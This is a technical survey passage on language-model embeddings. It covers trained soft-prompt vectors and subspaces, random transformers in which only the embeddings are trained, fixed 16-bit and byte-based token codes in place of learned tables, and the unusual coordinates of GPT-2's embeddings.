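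The trained vectors also depended on the model they were trained for. Trabucco and colleagues fitted a linear map from one model's embeddings to another's, using more than 40,000 shared words. After translation, the vectors of ordinary words held out of the fitting worked almost as well as the second model's own vectors, but the trained vectors lost much of their effect. The models therefore arrange ordinary words in similar ways, while the trained vectors rely on details of one network. The paper cites earlier work on language models that also found that the words nearest to soft prompts are often unrelated to the task.

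### A small subspace or many solutions?

Many different input vectors can have the same effect on a frozen model. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same 64-token text from different random starts, using Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B. Almost no pair had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the similarities overlapped considerably with those between vectors for different texts. Tarasov and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, even from the same start, produced equally good vectors that were far apart and nearly orthogonal.

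A small relevant subspace would explain why the solutions are nearly orthogonal, because they would only have to agree within it. But nearly orthogonal solutions could also arise if the model uses most directions and there are many ways to encode the same text.

The two explanations make different predictions about mixtures. Suppose that two solutions e₁ and e₂ have the same relevant part r. Then the relevant part of θe₁ + (1 − θ)e₂ is

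θr + (1 − θ)r = r,

so every point on the line between them should also work. Kuratov and colleagues tried this with 32 vectors for one text, and found errors along the line in every case they examined. That is evidence against one fixed set of relevant values, though not conclusive. Halfway between two orthogonal vectors the irrelevant parts partly cancel, so normalisation makes r up to 1.4 times as large. The optimizer had also stopped as soon as the reconstruction was perfect, which may have left little margin for such a change.

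A curved path could still connect the solutions, so the errors do not mean that each one is isolated. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) trained two vectors to make a frozen model output hundreds of tokens in a single pass. Tarasov and colleagues report that Mezentsev and Oseledets found that the solutions form connected local regions.

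The amount of stored text also limits how small the subspace can be. At 16 bits per number, storing about 4,870 bits takes at least roughly 300 coordinates, even if the model could use every bit. A subspace of 16 directions might be enough to identify an ordinary token, but it could not hold 1,500 tokens of a book.

As Tarasov and colleagues lengthened a text one token at a time, the successive vectors for it stayed close to a subspace of 30 to 100 dimensions, which contained 99% of their variance. This looks more like evidence for a small subspace, but it describes a single optimizer path, on which each solution starts from the previous one. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 83 dimensions contained 99% of the variance, but rebuilding a vector well enough to reproduce the text took substantially more, so some of the remaining 1% was needed too.

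They also tested directly whether different texts share a subspace. For SmolLM2-1.7B, they wrote each vector as

e = Wz + b,

where z has 256 entries and W and b convert them into a full vector of 2,048. When they trained W, b and z separately for each text, the vectors held 957 tokens on average. This says nothing about a small subspace, because with b free to change, e can be any vector at all. Sharing one W and b among 50 texts reduced the average only to 742 tokens, which looks like much better evidence. But when they froze the shared W and b and trained only z for 50 new texts, the average collapsed to 8.7 tokens.

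The shared W has more than 524,000 entries, while the information stored for all 50 texts totals about 128,000 bits. W could therefore have encoded much of the content of those particular texts instead of directions that suit any text. That would be harder if W were trained on thousands of texts, so the failure doesn't rule out a general subspace of 256 dimensions. But it shows that success on the texts used to fit W is not evidence that such a subspace exists.

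The "bark" experiment leaves the question open for a different reason. Wherever the gradient g is not zero, moving along it changes the loss, and to first order the shortest move that changes the loss by c has length c/|g|. A nearby solution can therefore exist around almost any starting vector, even if the useful direction is different at each one. Training can converge from random starts as long as the gradients keep giving a direction that lowers the loss, whether or not they all lie in the same few dimensions.

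A small subspace remains most plausible for requests such as "be brief", which ask for something the model can already do. To test this, one could train new words for many such behaviours, find the k main directions of their displacements, and train words for other behaviours using only those directions. If a small k closed most of the gap to unrestricted training, and k random directions did not, the model would have a small subspace for this kind of request, regardless of the cosine similarities between the trained rows.

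## Random transformers in which only the embeddings are trained

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) found that a transformer with random weights can learn to add ten-digit numbers when only its embeddings are trained. Mistral could already write short answers before anyone trained a new word to trigger them, but a random network has no such abilities to trigger. The paper explains the result by *subspace selection*, in which training moves the embeddings into a few directions where the random layers happen to compute something useful.

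### What they trained

Zhong and Andreas trained only the input embeddings, the output embeddings and the position embeddings, which add a vector for each place in the sequence. The input and output embeddings did not share weights. Every attention and feed-forward weight kept its random starting value, and the normalisation layers kept their default settings. For most tasks, the models used GPT-2's architecture with two layers and a width of 1,024, which is the number of entries in each embedding. The frozen layers had 25.2 million parameters, while the trained embeddings had 626,688 in one task and 90,112 in another, which had a vocabulary of four tokens.

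Four tasks have answers that follow from a rule. In modular addition, the model reads two numbers from 0 to 198 and predicts the remainder when their sum is divided by 199. In the needle task, it reads up to 30 marker-value pairs, then one of the markers again, and returns that marker's value. The other two tasks are adding ten-digit numbers written in reverse and checking whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is balanced. The table gives median test accuracy over ten random initialisations, with an LSTM, an older recurrent network, for comparison.

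| Model | Width | Modular addition | Needle | Decimal addition | Parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | 16 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 26.6% | 87.3% |
| Fully trained transformer | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Fully trained transformer | 16 | 97.2% | 12.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Fully trained LSTM | 1,024 | 100% | 99.5% | 53.0% | 100% |

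The random network needs far more width. With 16 entries per vector, full training nearly solves modular addition, while embedding-only training barely beats guessing.

The parentheses task is the least informative, because a transformer with attention replaced by a plain running sum still scored 97% on it, compared with 18% on the needle task and 26% on decimal addition. The fully trained model's 92.3% on parentheses probably reflects poor training settings, as Zhong and Andreas acknowledge, so it isn't evidence that random layers are better.

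Most of the adaptation happened at the input. Training the token and position embeddings with a random output table was enough to reach 100% on every task except modular addition. Training only the output table gave 17.7% on the needle task and 27.3% on decimal addition, about the same as the running sum.

In modular addition, a model with only its input side trained got 68.3% of the training pairs right but only 1.2% of the held-out pairs. When Zhong and Andreas trained all three tables, the number embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained models. If the number *a* sits at an angle proportional to *a*, with 199 steps to a full turn, adding angles wraps around exactly as the task requires. But the answers then also have to lie on a circle in the output table, and random output rows don't, which may explain the low held-out accuracy.

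### How training selects a subspace

Suppose that all input rows lie in a subspace of *k* dimensions. Each row is then e = Az, where z holds *k* numbers for the token and the matrix A, with *d* rows and *k* columns, turns them into a full vector of width *d*. Leaving normalisation aside, an attention head scores how strongly one token attends to another by eᵀWe′, where W is the product of its frozen query and key matrices. Substituting gives

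eᵀWe′ = zᵀ(AᵀWA)z′.

On this subspace, the head behaves like a small head with the *k*-by-*k* matrix AᵀWA. Training can't change W, but by changing A it can change which small head the random one imitates. A has dk entries and the small matrix has k², so with d = 1,024 and k = 6, training can adjust 6,144 numbers to set 36 values. A must also meet the requirements of every other head and feed-forward layer, so the width d has to be large compared with the number of dimensions the task needs.

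Training moves each embedding row in whatever directions lower the loss, using gradients passed back through the frozen layers, without explicitly searching for a subspace. Changes that make use of the same part of the random computation point in related directions, so the rows come to differ mainly along those directions. The hidden states after each layer then vary mainly along the directions to which that layer maps these differences, and training adjusts the output table to decode the answer from them.

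Zhong and Andreas also construct small solutions by hand. For modular addition, they use three copies of a two-dimensional algorithm, so six dimensions are enough. Their bound for the needle task is much looser, at twice the vocabulary size. With the 256 tokens in their model, this is 512 dimensions, or half the width of the network.

### How much of the variance lies in ten directions

To measure the concentration, Zhong and Andreas computed the principal components (the directions of greatest variance) of the embeddings and hidden states. The table shows the share of variance in the top ten components. It includes two harder tasks, memorisation at width 128 and language modelling at width 512.

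| Task | Random layers: embeddings | Random layers: last layer | Fully trained: embeddings | Fully trained: last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 72.9% | 44.7% | 42.0% | 13.8% |
| Decimal addition | 55.1% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 87.3% |
| Needle | 31.3% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 47.7% |
| Parentheses | 74.9% | 80.9% | 72.0% | 98.2% |
| Memorisation | 27.5% | 24.7% | 15.0% | 23.4% |
| Language modelling | 43.0% | 31.7% | 29.5% | 17.6% |

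In the random networks, the ten most variable coordinates accounted for only 1.6% to 4.9% of the variance on the first four tasks, so the selected directions mix many coordinates.

Some of the concentration comes from the tasks. The parentheses model has four token rows and 80 position rows, so its embeddings span at most 84 directions regardless of training. Finding 75% of the variance in ten of 84 directions is less surprising than in ten of 1,024. Measuring the same networks before training would show how much of the concentration comes from training.

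These figures also give a rough estimate of how far the embedding rows turned during training. In modular addition, 27% of the variance lies outside the top ten directions. If this is what remains of the random initialization, and the learned part is orthogonal to it, a typical row has a cosine similarity of about √0.27, or 0.52, with its initial value. A row could then hold all the information required for the task in a few directions and still have substantial cosine similarity with its random initial value.

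### Where random layers fail

If random layers can compute only within a small subspace, training only the embeddings should fail on tasks that need many dimensions. Zhong and Andreas tested this by training the embeddings of random transformers to match the predicted probabilities of other random transformers on random sequences of 40 tokens. The target transformers had three layers, a vocabulary of 512 tokens and widths from 4 to 128, with enlarged weights to make their behaviour more varied. The imitators' error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 16 to 32. Imitators with all their weights trained had much lower error.

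The average entropy of the wider targets' predictions stayed between 2.89 and 3.02, so these targets were not simply less predictable. But they had more parameters to copy, which means the test varied the amount of information as well as the number of dimensions.

Full training and embedding-only training differ more clearly on memorisation, because it has no rule to exploit. The model had to learn a random one of 512 answers for each of 262,144 token pairs. Full training got 80.5% right and stored 2.88 bits per trained parameter, while embedding-only training got 4.5% right and stored 0.41 bits. A token's embedding is the same in every pair, so the frozen layers have to combine two embeddings into an answer specific to that pair, and training can't adjust how they do it.

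For language, Zhong and Andreas used TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories. A random network of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64 (a perplexity of about 14), against 1.35 (about 4) for the best fully trained models. A fully trained model with a width of only 32 did about as well as the random one. The random network's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but events did not follow from one another. Some of this ability may come from the direct path that bypasses the layers. Comparing the random network with a model that has only this path would show what the random layers contribute.

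### More layers make it worse

Random networks with four layers had a higher loss on the stories than those with two. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect of depth on decimal addition in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, using random transformers based on the Llama architecture. Accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight and 22.9% with sixteen, no better than the running sum in the earlier experiments.

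They blame *rank collapse*, in which the hidden states of different tokens become increasingly alike as they pass through random layers. In their models, the covariance between the last-layer states of different tokens rose from 0.002 with two layers to 0.054 with 32. A network with specially scaled random attention and trained feed-forward layers did not show this rise, and it solved addition at all three depths.

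Dong and colleagues suggest that rank collapse also explains subspace selection, but the variance shares give this only weak support. If collapse squeezed the states into fewer directions at each layer, variance should be more concentrated in the last layer than in the embeddings, but it was less concentrated in four of the six tasks. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean, though, so these figures would not show a collapse onto one shared vector. Collapse convincingly explains why deep random networks fail, but it is a less convincing explanation for the low dimension of two-layer networks.

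Dong and colleagues also froze one part of the model at a time. Freezing only the query and key matrices raised the loss on educational web text from 3.05 to 3.16. Freezing only the feed-forward layers reduced memorisation from 2.98 to 1.13 bits per trained parameter. Random attention scores therefore account for a small part of the random transformer's worse performance, and freezing the weights that transform and store information accounts for a larger part.

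### Is the ability in the layers or in the embeddings?

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities exist in a transformer before training, and that the embeddings only give access to them. Later theory makes the embeddings look more like a program that the random layers execute. Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, proved that a random transformer with only attention layers can, with probability 1, reproduce any smaller transformer with the same number of layers and heads exactly, through a suitable choice of input embeddings. With *H* heads (two or more) and *L* layers, it is enough for the random network to have a width of

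2H(Hᴸ − 1)d / (H − 1) + Hᴸ d_in,

where *d* is the width of each head and d_in is the width of the smaller transformer's input.

The width grows exponentially with depth because information can pass through any of *H* heads at each layer, and the embedding has to carry separate content for each of the Hᴸ possible routes. With two heads, three layers, d = 28 and d_in = 30, the formula gives 1,024. With 12 heads and 12 layers, as in the smallest GPT-2, Hᴸ alone is about 9 trillion. The construction in the proof copies the smaller network's attention patterns, and any construction that does this needs a width of at least H^(L/2), which is still 3 million in the GPT-2 example.

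If almost every sufficiently wide random network can imitate every small transformer, then success at addition does not show that a particular random network contains an addition circuit. It may show only that the layers are varied enough for such a circuit to be built by training the embeddings. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result for soft prompts. One random attention layer can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions if it receives prompt vectors calculated for that function and the layer's weights.

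The theorem about small transformers covers networks that train poorly. One task requires finding the token that followed a given token earlier in the sequence, then doing the same for the token found. The attention-only random network got 30.5% right on this task, compared with 20% for guessing. Adding residual connections and layer normalisation raised this to 85.7%, but the proof does not extend to standard layer normalisation. Liu, Andoni and Hsu suggest that the attention-only network can represent the solution but that the solution is hard to find by gradient descent.

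Width can't make up for untrained layers on every task. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, attached small trained input and output maps to six frozen layers of Gemma 4 31B and to a random six-layer transformer of the same width, 5,376. Gemma's error per bit was 0.18 on copying and 0.21 on binary addition, compared with about 0.30 and 0.38 for the random layers. Guessing gives 0.5. On a third task, predicting a simple cellular automaton, the random layers learned almost nothing. The comparison used only two random networks, and six layers may be deep enough for rank collapse to affect the results.

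### Why this doesn't settle how trained networks work

In a random network, the embeddings must be trained to use directions that suit the fixed layers. In ordinary training, the layers can also learn to use whatever directions the embeddings occupy, so there is less pressure to fit everything into a few of them. This is consistent with the language modeling results, where ten directions held 17.6% of the last layer's variance in the fully trained model and 31.7% in the random one. On decimal addition, variance was more concentrated in the fully trained network, so the random network's dimension is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the trained network's. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training refines the same mechanisms or finds entirely different ones.

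As with the vectors that stored whole texts, a subspace that explains a large share of the variance is not necessarily enough for the task. A more direct test is to remove directions and measure performance. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that small trained networks kept at least 99.26% of their test accuracy when restricted to their leading directions. When restricted to random subspaces of the same dimension, a feed-forward network kept 22.7% and a transformer at most 12.5%.

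Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested candidate subspaces by removing either the subspace or everything outside it. In each of three small transformers trained to predict a random process with four states, three of the 64 hidden dimensions were enough for full accuracy, and removing those three reduced accuracy to chance. The subspaces in the three networks were nearly orthogonal, at angles of 75° to 90°, but after a linear map their contents correlated at about 0.99. Different fully trained networks can therefore hold the same information in very different small subspaces.

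These tests concern hidden states in narrow tasks, not the embedding table of a general language model. The number of dimensions also depends on whether we count those sufficient for the task or those that must be removed before the network fails. When Schiffman kept training networks on modular addition with weight decay, the subspace grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions. The first count stayed about the same, but the second rose sharply because training had copied the same computation into many more directions.

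## Sixteen fixed bits per token in place of a learned table

Zhong and Andreas froze the layers and trained the embeddings. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) instead fixed the input embeddings, giving each token a 16-bit code, and trained the layers and the output table as usual. The resulting models work, though somewhat less well than one with a learned input table.

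Bochkov trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Each model made 100 billion next-token predictions during training. All five have a width of 2,048 and use the SmolLM2 tokenizer, which has 49,152 tokens. One model has an ordinary input table with 100.7 million parameters, 5.6% of its total, and the other four have no trainable input table.

### One token's code

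Sixteen bits have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, enough for 49,152 tokens, while 15 bits have only 32,768. Bochkov writes each token's number in binary, starting with the lowest place. Token number 1,000 is 8 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512, so its code is

0001 0111 1100 0000.

The layers expect 2,048 entries, so the model repeats the code 128 times. Entries 1, 17, 33 and so on all hold the first bit. The full vector has 768 ones and 1,280 zeros, and it is the same at the end of training as at the start. In symbols,

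x = Rc,

where c is the 16-bit code and R is a stack of 128 identity matrices, each 16 by 16. Every input is a combination of the 16 columns of R, so all the inputs lie in at most 16 of the 2,048 dimensions.

This is the minimum for binary codes of equal length. A general vector could in principle use a single coordinate to give every token its own value, but a network would have difficulty distinguishing values as close as 31,001 and 31,002.

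Cosine similarity between these vectors depends only on the token numbers. Token 1,001 differs from token 1,000 in one bit, and their cosine is 0.93. Token 1,024 has a single 1, in a position where token 1,000 has a 0, so their cosine is 0. Two random tokens have a cosine of about 0.5, because the vectors have no negative entries to cancel the positive ones.

Token 0, which marks the end of a text, is encoded as sixteen zeros. Its input is the zero vector, so if a context contains only this token, the model gives every next token the same probability. When token 0 follows other tokens, it can still receive information from them through attention.

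### The learned table does better

Bochkov also tested recoded codes, in which a fixed rule scrambles the bits, and normalised codes, which all have the same length as a newly initialised learned row. The fourth fixed-input model uses plain codes and has 25 layers instead of 24. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, in per cent.

| Test | Guessing | Learned table | Plain codes | Recoded | Extra layer | Normalised |
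|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 25 | 57.79 | 52.40 | 51.44 | 52.85 | 53.34 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | near 0 | 47.72 | 42.75 | 42.29 | 42.85 | 44.52 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25 | 66.04 | 61.53 | 60.73 | 63.47 | 64.39 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 72.69 | 70.51 | 71.16 | 70.46 | 71.49 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 58.56 | 55.33 | 55.01 | 54.70 | 57.46 |

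The model with a learned table scores 4.45 points higher than the best fixed variant on HellaSwag and 3.20 points higher on LAMBADA. Bochkov trained each large model only once, so how much scores vary between random seeds is unknown. But the four fixed-input models differ by at most 1.9 points on HellaSwag and 2.2 on LAMBADA, despite having different codes and depths. The learned table's lead is therefore probably not due to chance, though the order of the fixed variants could easily be.

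More training may not close the gap. Between 48 billion and 100 billion predictions, the learned table's lead over the normalised codes grew from 1.5 to 3.2 points on LAMBADA and stayed at about 4.4 on HellaSwag. Halfway through training, the learned table scored 54.24% on HellaSwag, higher than any fixed variant scored at the end.

All five models scored close to chance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on CommonsenseQA, so their similar scores on these tests are not evidence that fixed codes preserve knowledge.

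### What the variants test

Normalising the codes tests whether the plain ones are too long. After repetition, a code with eight ones has a length of √(8 × 128) = 32, about 35 times the length of a new row in a learned table, which is 0.9. Lengths range from 11 for a code with a single 1 to 44 for one with fifteen. The layers add their outputs to the unnormalised input, so it is hard for the early layers to change the direction of a very long input. Bochkov's normalisation gives every code except token 0's a length of 0.9.

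The normalised model scored 1.8 points higher than the plain one on LAMBADA, both halfway through training and at the end. Both measurements come from the same pair of runs, so the second does not replicate the first. The final difference is slightly less than two standard errors, if the errors of the two scores are independent, and the two runs were not trained on exactly the same samples of text. Even if the benefit is real, the experiment does not show whether it comes from making the vectors shorter or making their lengths more equal.

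Recoding the tokens tests whether the choice of code matters. Each new bit is the parity of at least four old bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The rule is reversible, so every token still has its own code, but it changes which tokens share bits. Tokens 1,000 and 1,001, which differed in one bit, now differ in at least four. The recoded model scored about 1 point lower than the plain one on HellaSwag and 0.5 points lower on LAMBADA, so the models do not depend heavily on one particular assignment of codes to tokens.

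Adding an extra layer tests whether the fixed-input models do worse only because they have fewer parameters. The layer has 67.1 million parameters, two thirds as many as were removed with the table. It raised accuracy by 1.9 points on ARC-Easy, but by less than half a point on HellaSwag and 0.1 points on LAMBADA. On those last two tests, a general-purpose layer did little to make up for the loss of a separate trainable vector per token.

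The model with the extra layer did better on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Its word-level perplexity fell from 20.71 to 18.69 in the second half of training. The normalised model's perplexity fell only from 20.36 to 20.17, even though its accuracy on LAMBADA and HellaSwag kept rising. The best fixed variant therefore depends on the test. Bochkov did not combine normalisation with the extra layer.

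### Three seeds at a smaller scale

Bochkov (2026), in *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, repeated the comparison with smaller models and three seeds per variant. The models have 32 layers, a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so they use every possible 16-bit code. Removing the input table cuts 67.1 million of the 537.2 million parameters. Mean perplexity on held-out text was 2.44 with a learned table, 2.36 with plain codes and 2.39 with recoded ones, although the recoded models trained on 5% less text.

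Within each variant, results differed by 4.5% to 4.8% across seeds, more than the 3.3% difference between the learned table and the plain codes. The study therefore shows that training succeeds repeatedly without a learned input table, but not that fixed codes are better.

The learned table may have had no advantage here because the small models had only about 5,200 updates, compared with 381,000 for the large ones. The small models were also probably far from their best, since the 32-layer version with a learned table did no better than a 16-layer one, which had a perplexity of 2.42. Bochkov cautions that the comparison across depths does not isolate the effect of depth. The large models are a better guide to how much a well-trained model loses by using fixed inputs, even though each was trained with only one seed.

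### Identifying a token and knowing about it

A learned input row identifies its token, because no other token has the same row, and it can also store what the model has learned about that token. Bochkov's codes only identify the token. The code for "dog" contains no information about animals, and training cannot change it.

The layers have to supply the rest, and the first attention step can do little of this work. Multiplying an input by a learned matrix W gives

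Wx = WRc = Bc,

where B = WR has only 16 columns. Leaving normalisation aside, the result for any token is the sum of the columns for the bits that are 1 in its code. The matrix cannot give "dog" a vector of its own without changing the vectors of the tokens that share its bits. The direct path to the output has the same limitation, so with fixed codes nearly all pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" have to go through the layers.

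A feed-forward network can separate the tokens because it is not linear. Consider a neuron that adds the bits that are 1 in a given token's code, subtracts all the others, subtracts h − 1, where *h* is the number of ones in the code, and replaces a negative result with zero:

max(0, Σ_{j in A} cⱼ − Σ_{j not in A} cⱼ − (h − 1)).

Here A is the set of positions where the code has a 1. Token 1,000 has six ones, so its own neuron gives 6 − 5 = 1. Token 1,001 has one extra 1, so the same neuron gives 6 − 1 − 5 = 0. Every other code is missing at least one of the six ones or has at least one extra, so it also gives 0. The neuron's output weights can then write any vector into the residual stream, as looking up a learned row does.

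Rebuilding the whole table this way would take 49,152 neurons, as many as there are in six of the large model's layers. Bochkov's layers use a smoother function and no constant term, and nothing suggests that they have a separate neuron for each token. The construction shows only that later layers can work from a token's identity alone.

It also suggests why a learned table helps. Animal names are scattered across the token numbers, so one neuron is unlikely to pick them all out from their bits. A learned table can place them close together before the first layer, so one neuron can respond to the whole group. Papadimitriou and Prince found that Pythia's input table acquires linguistic structure of this kind early in training. Bochkov's results suggest that this structure is useful but that a model can do without it at the input.

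The output table remains fully trainable in all of these models. In the large ones it has 100.7 million parameters, with a separate vector of 2,048 numbers for every token. The models may therefore store a lot of knowledge about "dog" in the output vector used to predict it. To show that a model can work without any learned token-specific vectors, researchers would have to replace the output table too.

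Sixteen dimensions are enough to identify a token in these models, but a learned table may spread the same information over many more. The result does not show how many dimensions a learned table uses, or whether individual coordinates of its rows identify tokens.

### Token numbers are not arbitrary

The codes are not learned, but the token numbers may carry information from the tokenizer. SmolLM2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent pieces into a new token. Tokens are numbered in the order they are created, so low numbers tend to belong to common tokens.

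In the plain codes, the two highest bits are both 0 for tokens 0 to 16,383. If the numbering followed frequency exactly and frequencies followed Zipf's law, this third of the vocabulary would make up about 90% of running text. The first layer could then distinguish common tokens from rare ones using only those two bits. Frequency is useful to a language model, and learned tables come to reflect it too.

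Recoding hides this information without removing it. The rule is reversible, so each old bit is the parity of some set of new bits. Computing the parity of several bits takes more than a single matrix multiplication. A feed-forward network can do it, but parities are hard to learn by gradient descent. The recoded model's slightly lower scores could reflect a small loss of useful information, but with one seed they could also be due to chance.

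A similar problem applies to the smaller models. Bochkov describes their tokenizer as having "Unicode-compatible assignments". If single characters keep their Unicode numbers, the codes for each basic Latin capital and its small letter differ in one bit, as with "A" (65) and "a" (97). Characters of the same script would also share many high bits.

Shuffling the token numbers at random before training would be a simple control. It would keep the set of codes and their average similarity the same but remove any relation between a token's code and its frequency or spelling.

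### Pictures of tokens and random pixels

In earlier work, the fixed vectors contained information about spelling by design. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) drew each token in a standard font, shrank the drawing to 32 by 32 pixels, and turned the pixels into a vector using principal component analysis. The vectors all had length 1 and stayed frozen. In models with up to half a billion parameters, the training loss followed nearly the same curve as with a trainable table.

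Bochkov also found that models with frozen vectors did better on MMLU, with 22.29% against 11.37% in one pair. He proposed that trainable embeddings suffer from "representational interference" because they have to encode both a token's form and its meaning. But both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The result probably reflects how the test extracted or scored the answers, and it is not evidence of better reasoning. In the large 2026 models, the learned table did better on most tests where the scores were clearly above chance.

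A control model given images of random black and white pixels instead of the drawings also learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. Random images still identify the tokens, so the slower learning suggests that the drawings provide more than identity. Words with the same letters in similar places have similar drawings. Longer tokens have denser drawings because more letters have to fit in the same square, and the frozen vectors do cluster by token length.

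This makes the success of the binary codes harder to interpret. If random vectors slow training this much, the token numbers may have helped the binary codes. Or 16 dimensions may be easier to learn from than the random images' 1,024. Bochkov suggests comparing the normalised codes with 16 random Gaussian numbers per token, repeated and scaled in the same way. If the random numbers did equally well, the order of the tokens would not matter.

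### Codes built from bytes

*Kronecker Embeddings* makes spelling the basis of the code. The code has one slot for every combination of a byte value and a position in the token. With 256 byte values and 16 positions, this gives 4,096 slots. The token "cat" fills three of them, for "c" in first place, "a" in second and "t" in third, and each holds 1/√3. For a token with L bytes,

κ = (1/√L) Σₚ (byte at position p) ⊗ (position p),

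where the byte and the position are both one-hot vectors, and ⊗ combines them into a single one-hot vector over all the slots. A learned matrix then maps the code, after a further rescaling, to the model's width.

The cosine between two codes of equal length is the share of positions at which their bytes match. The word "separate" and its misspelling "seperate" match at seven of eight positions, so their cosine is 0.88. The cosine between "run" and "RUN" would be 0 because no bytes match.

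Unlike Bochkov's codes, these use a trained input matrix, which holds a vector for each byte in each position. Tokens with the same byte in the same position share that vector. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the matrix has 3.1 million, compared with 38.6 million for an ordinary embedding table.

After training on 2.5 billion tokens, the byte-coded model had a mean validation loss of 3.295 over three seeds, compared with 3.378 for a model with a learned table. The difference of 0.083 had a standard deviation of only 0.007. However, the baseline used one tied table for input and output, while the byte-coded model had a separate output table. The byte-coded model therefore had 3.1 million more trainable parameters, and its output vectors did not also have to serve as inputs. Without an untied baseline, it is impossible to say how much of the gain comes from the byte codes.

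The same study looked at what the first layers do with the codes. For words from six families, such as "nation" and its relatives, it measured the share of each word's ten nearest neighbours, by cosine after centring, that belonged to the same family.

| Representation | Learned table | Byte codes |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| After layer 1 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| After layer 2 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

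After two layers, the neighbours of "nation" were still strings such as "cation" and "vation" with byte codes, but with the learned table they had changed from words like "population" to ones like "fullback" and "Blackhawks".

The first two layers may add more to the byte codes than cosine similarity shows. In a companion run, the entries of the byte-coded input vectors had a typical size of about 1, compared with 0.020 to 0.026 for the learned table. If the same was true here, the byte-coded inputs were around 40 times longer than the learned ones, and the layers could add a great deal to them without changing their direction much. The neighbours would then stay the same even if later layers relied on what the first two had added.

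### When frozen random vectors are enough

*Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) found a much stricter condition for freezing embeddings. In its artificial task, each token stands for a combination of *m* yes-or-no concepts, so there are 2ᵐ tokens. The model has to name a hidden token from a context made up mostly of tokens that share many concepts with it. Frozen Gaussian vectors worked as long as they had more dimensions than there were tokens. With fewer, the model needed trained embeddings to reach good accuracy.

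The condition makes sense for their network, which has one attention layer and no feed-forward network. In that many dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the network can add up the vectors in a context without confusing the tokens. When the vectors overlap, nothing after the attention layer can separate them the way the single neuron above does. The network also ties its input and output embeddings, so freezing one freezes the other. Bochkov's models have feed-forward networks and a trained output table, which is probably why 16 dimensions are enough for 49,152 tokens.

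When Jiang and colleagues trained the embeddings in too few dimensions, the dot product of two different tokens' vectors fell roughly in a straight line with the number of concepts on which the tokens differed. For two binary codes written with +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the dot product falls exactly in a straight line with the number of bits on which they differ. Training had thus produced something close to a binary code in which each bit corresponds to a concept.

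### New random vectors for every text

Bochkov's codes are the same in every document, so the layers can learn about each token across documents. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) removed this consistency by drawing new Gaussian vectors for all tokens at the start of each text and using them for both input and output. A token keeps its vector within a text, so the model can detect when it recurs, but the vector for "e" in one text is unrelated to the vector for "e" in the next. The model has to infer what each symbol means from how it is used, as in solving a substitution cipher.

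This works surprisingly well with a vocabulary of 128 characters. After 511 characters of context, the model's perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. Huang and colleagues also trained a small probe on the model's internal states to predict the real letter behind each symbol. By the end of the text, the probe recovered cipher keys that were 99.6% correct on average.

The model was also better at tasks that depend only on the context. It correctly looked up a symbol in a short list of made-up pairs 92% of the time, compared with 49% for the standard model. Fixed identities let a model rely on what it already knows about a token, which doesn't help when the text gives the token a new meaning.

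With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap to the standard model closed much more slowly. A context of 512 tokens contains only a small part of such a vocabulary, and many of those tokens occur just once. Huang and colleagues proved that an ideal model of this kind approaches the standard one as the context grows, but their proof requires the context to grow slightly faster than the vocabulary. For Bochkov's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the context would have to be far longer than the 2,048 tokens the large models process at once. A code that stays the same across documents avoids this problem, even if it contains only the token's number.

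## What single coordinates and directions carry in GPT-2, GPT-J and later models

In Bochkov's models, every coordinate of an input vector holds a known bit of the token's ID number. In a learned embedding table, training determines what each coordinate holds, and researchers have to infer it from the trained values.

### GPT-2's unusual coordinates

The smallest GPT-2 uses one embedding table of 50,257 rows and 768 columns for both input and output. Plots from an informal inspection in 2021 showed that many columns had roughly the same distribution of values, centred near zero, but a few had means far from zero and a smaller spread.

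GPT-2 adds a learned position embedding to each input row, so one guess was that position embeddings use the unusual coordinates. Measurements supported this, showing that position embeddings are near zero in most coordinates and vary widely in a distinct group that includes most of the unusual ones. It would be useful for token embeddings to vary little in those coordinates, because larger differences between tokens would obscure the position.

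The large means are harder to explain, and they may have little to do with positions. GPT-J, a later model from EleutherAI, encodes positions inside its attention layers and adds no position embeddings to its input. *Mapping the semantic void* still reports a large mean for GPT-J: its token embeddings have a typical length of about 2, and their mean vector has a length of 1.72.

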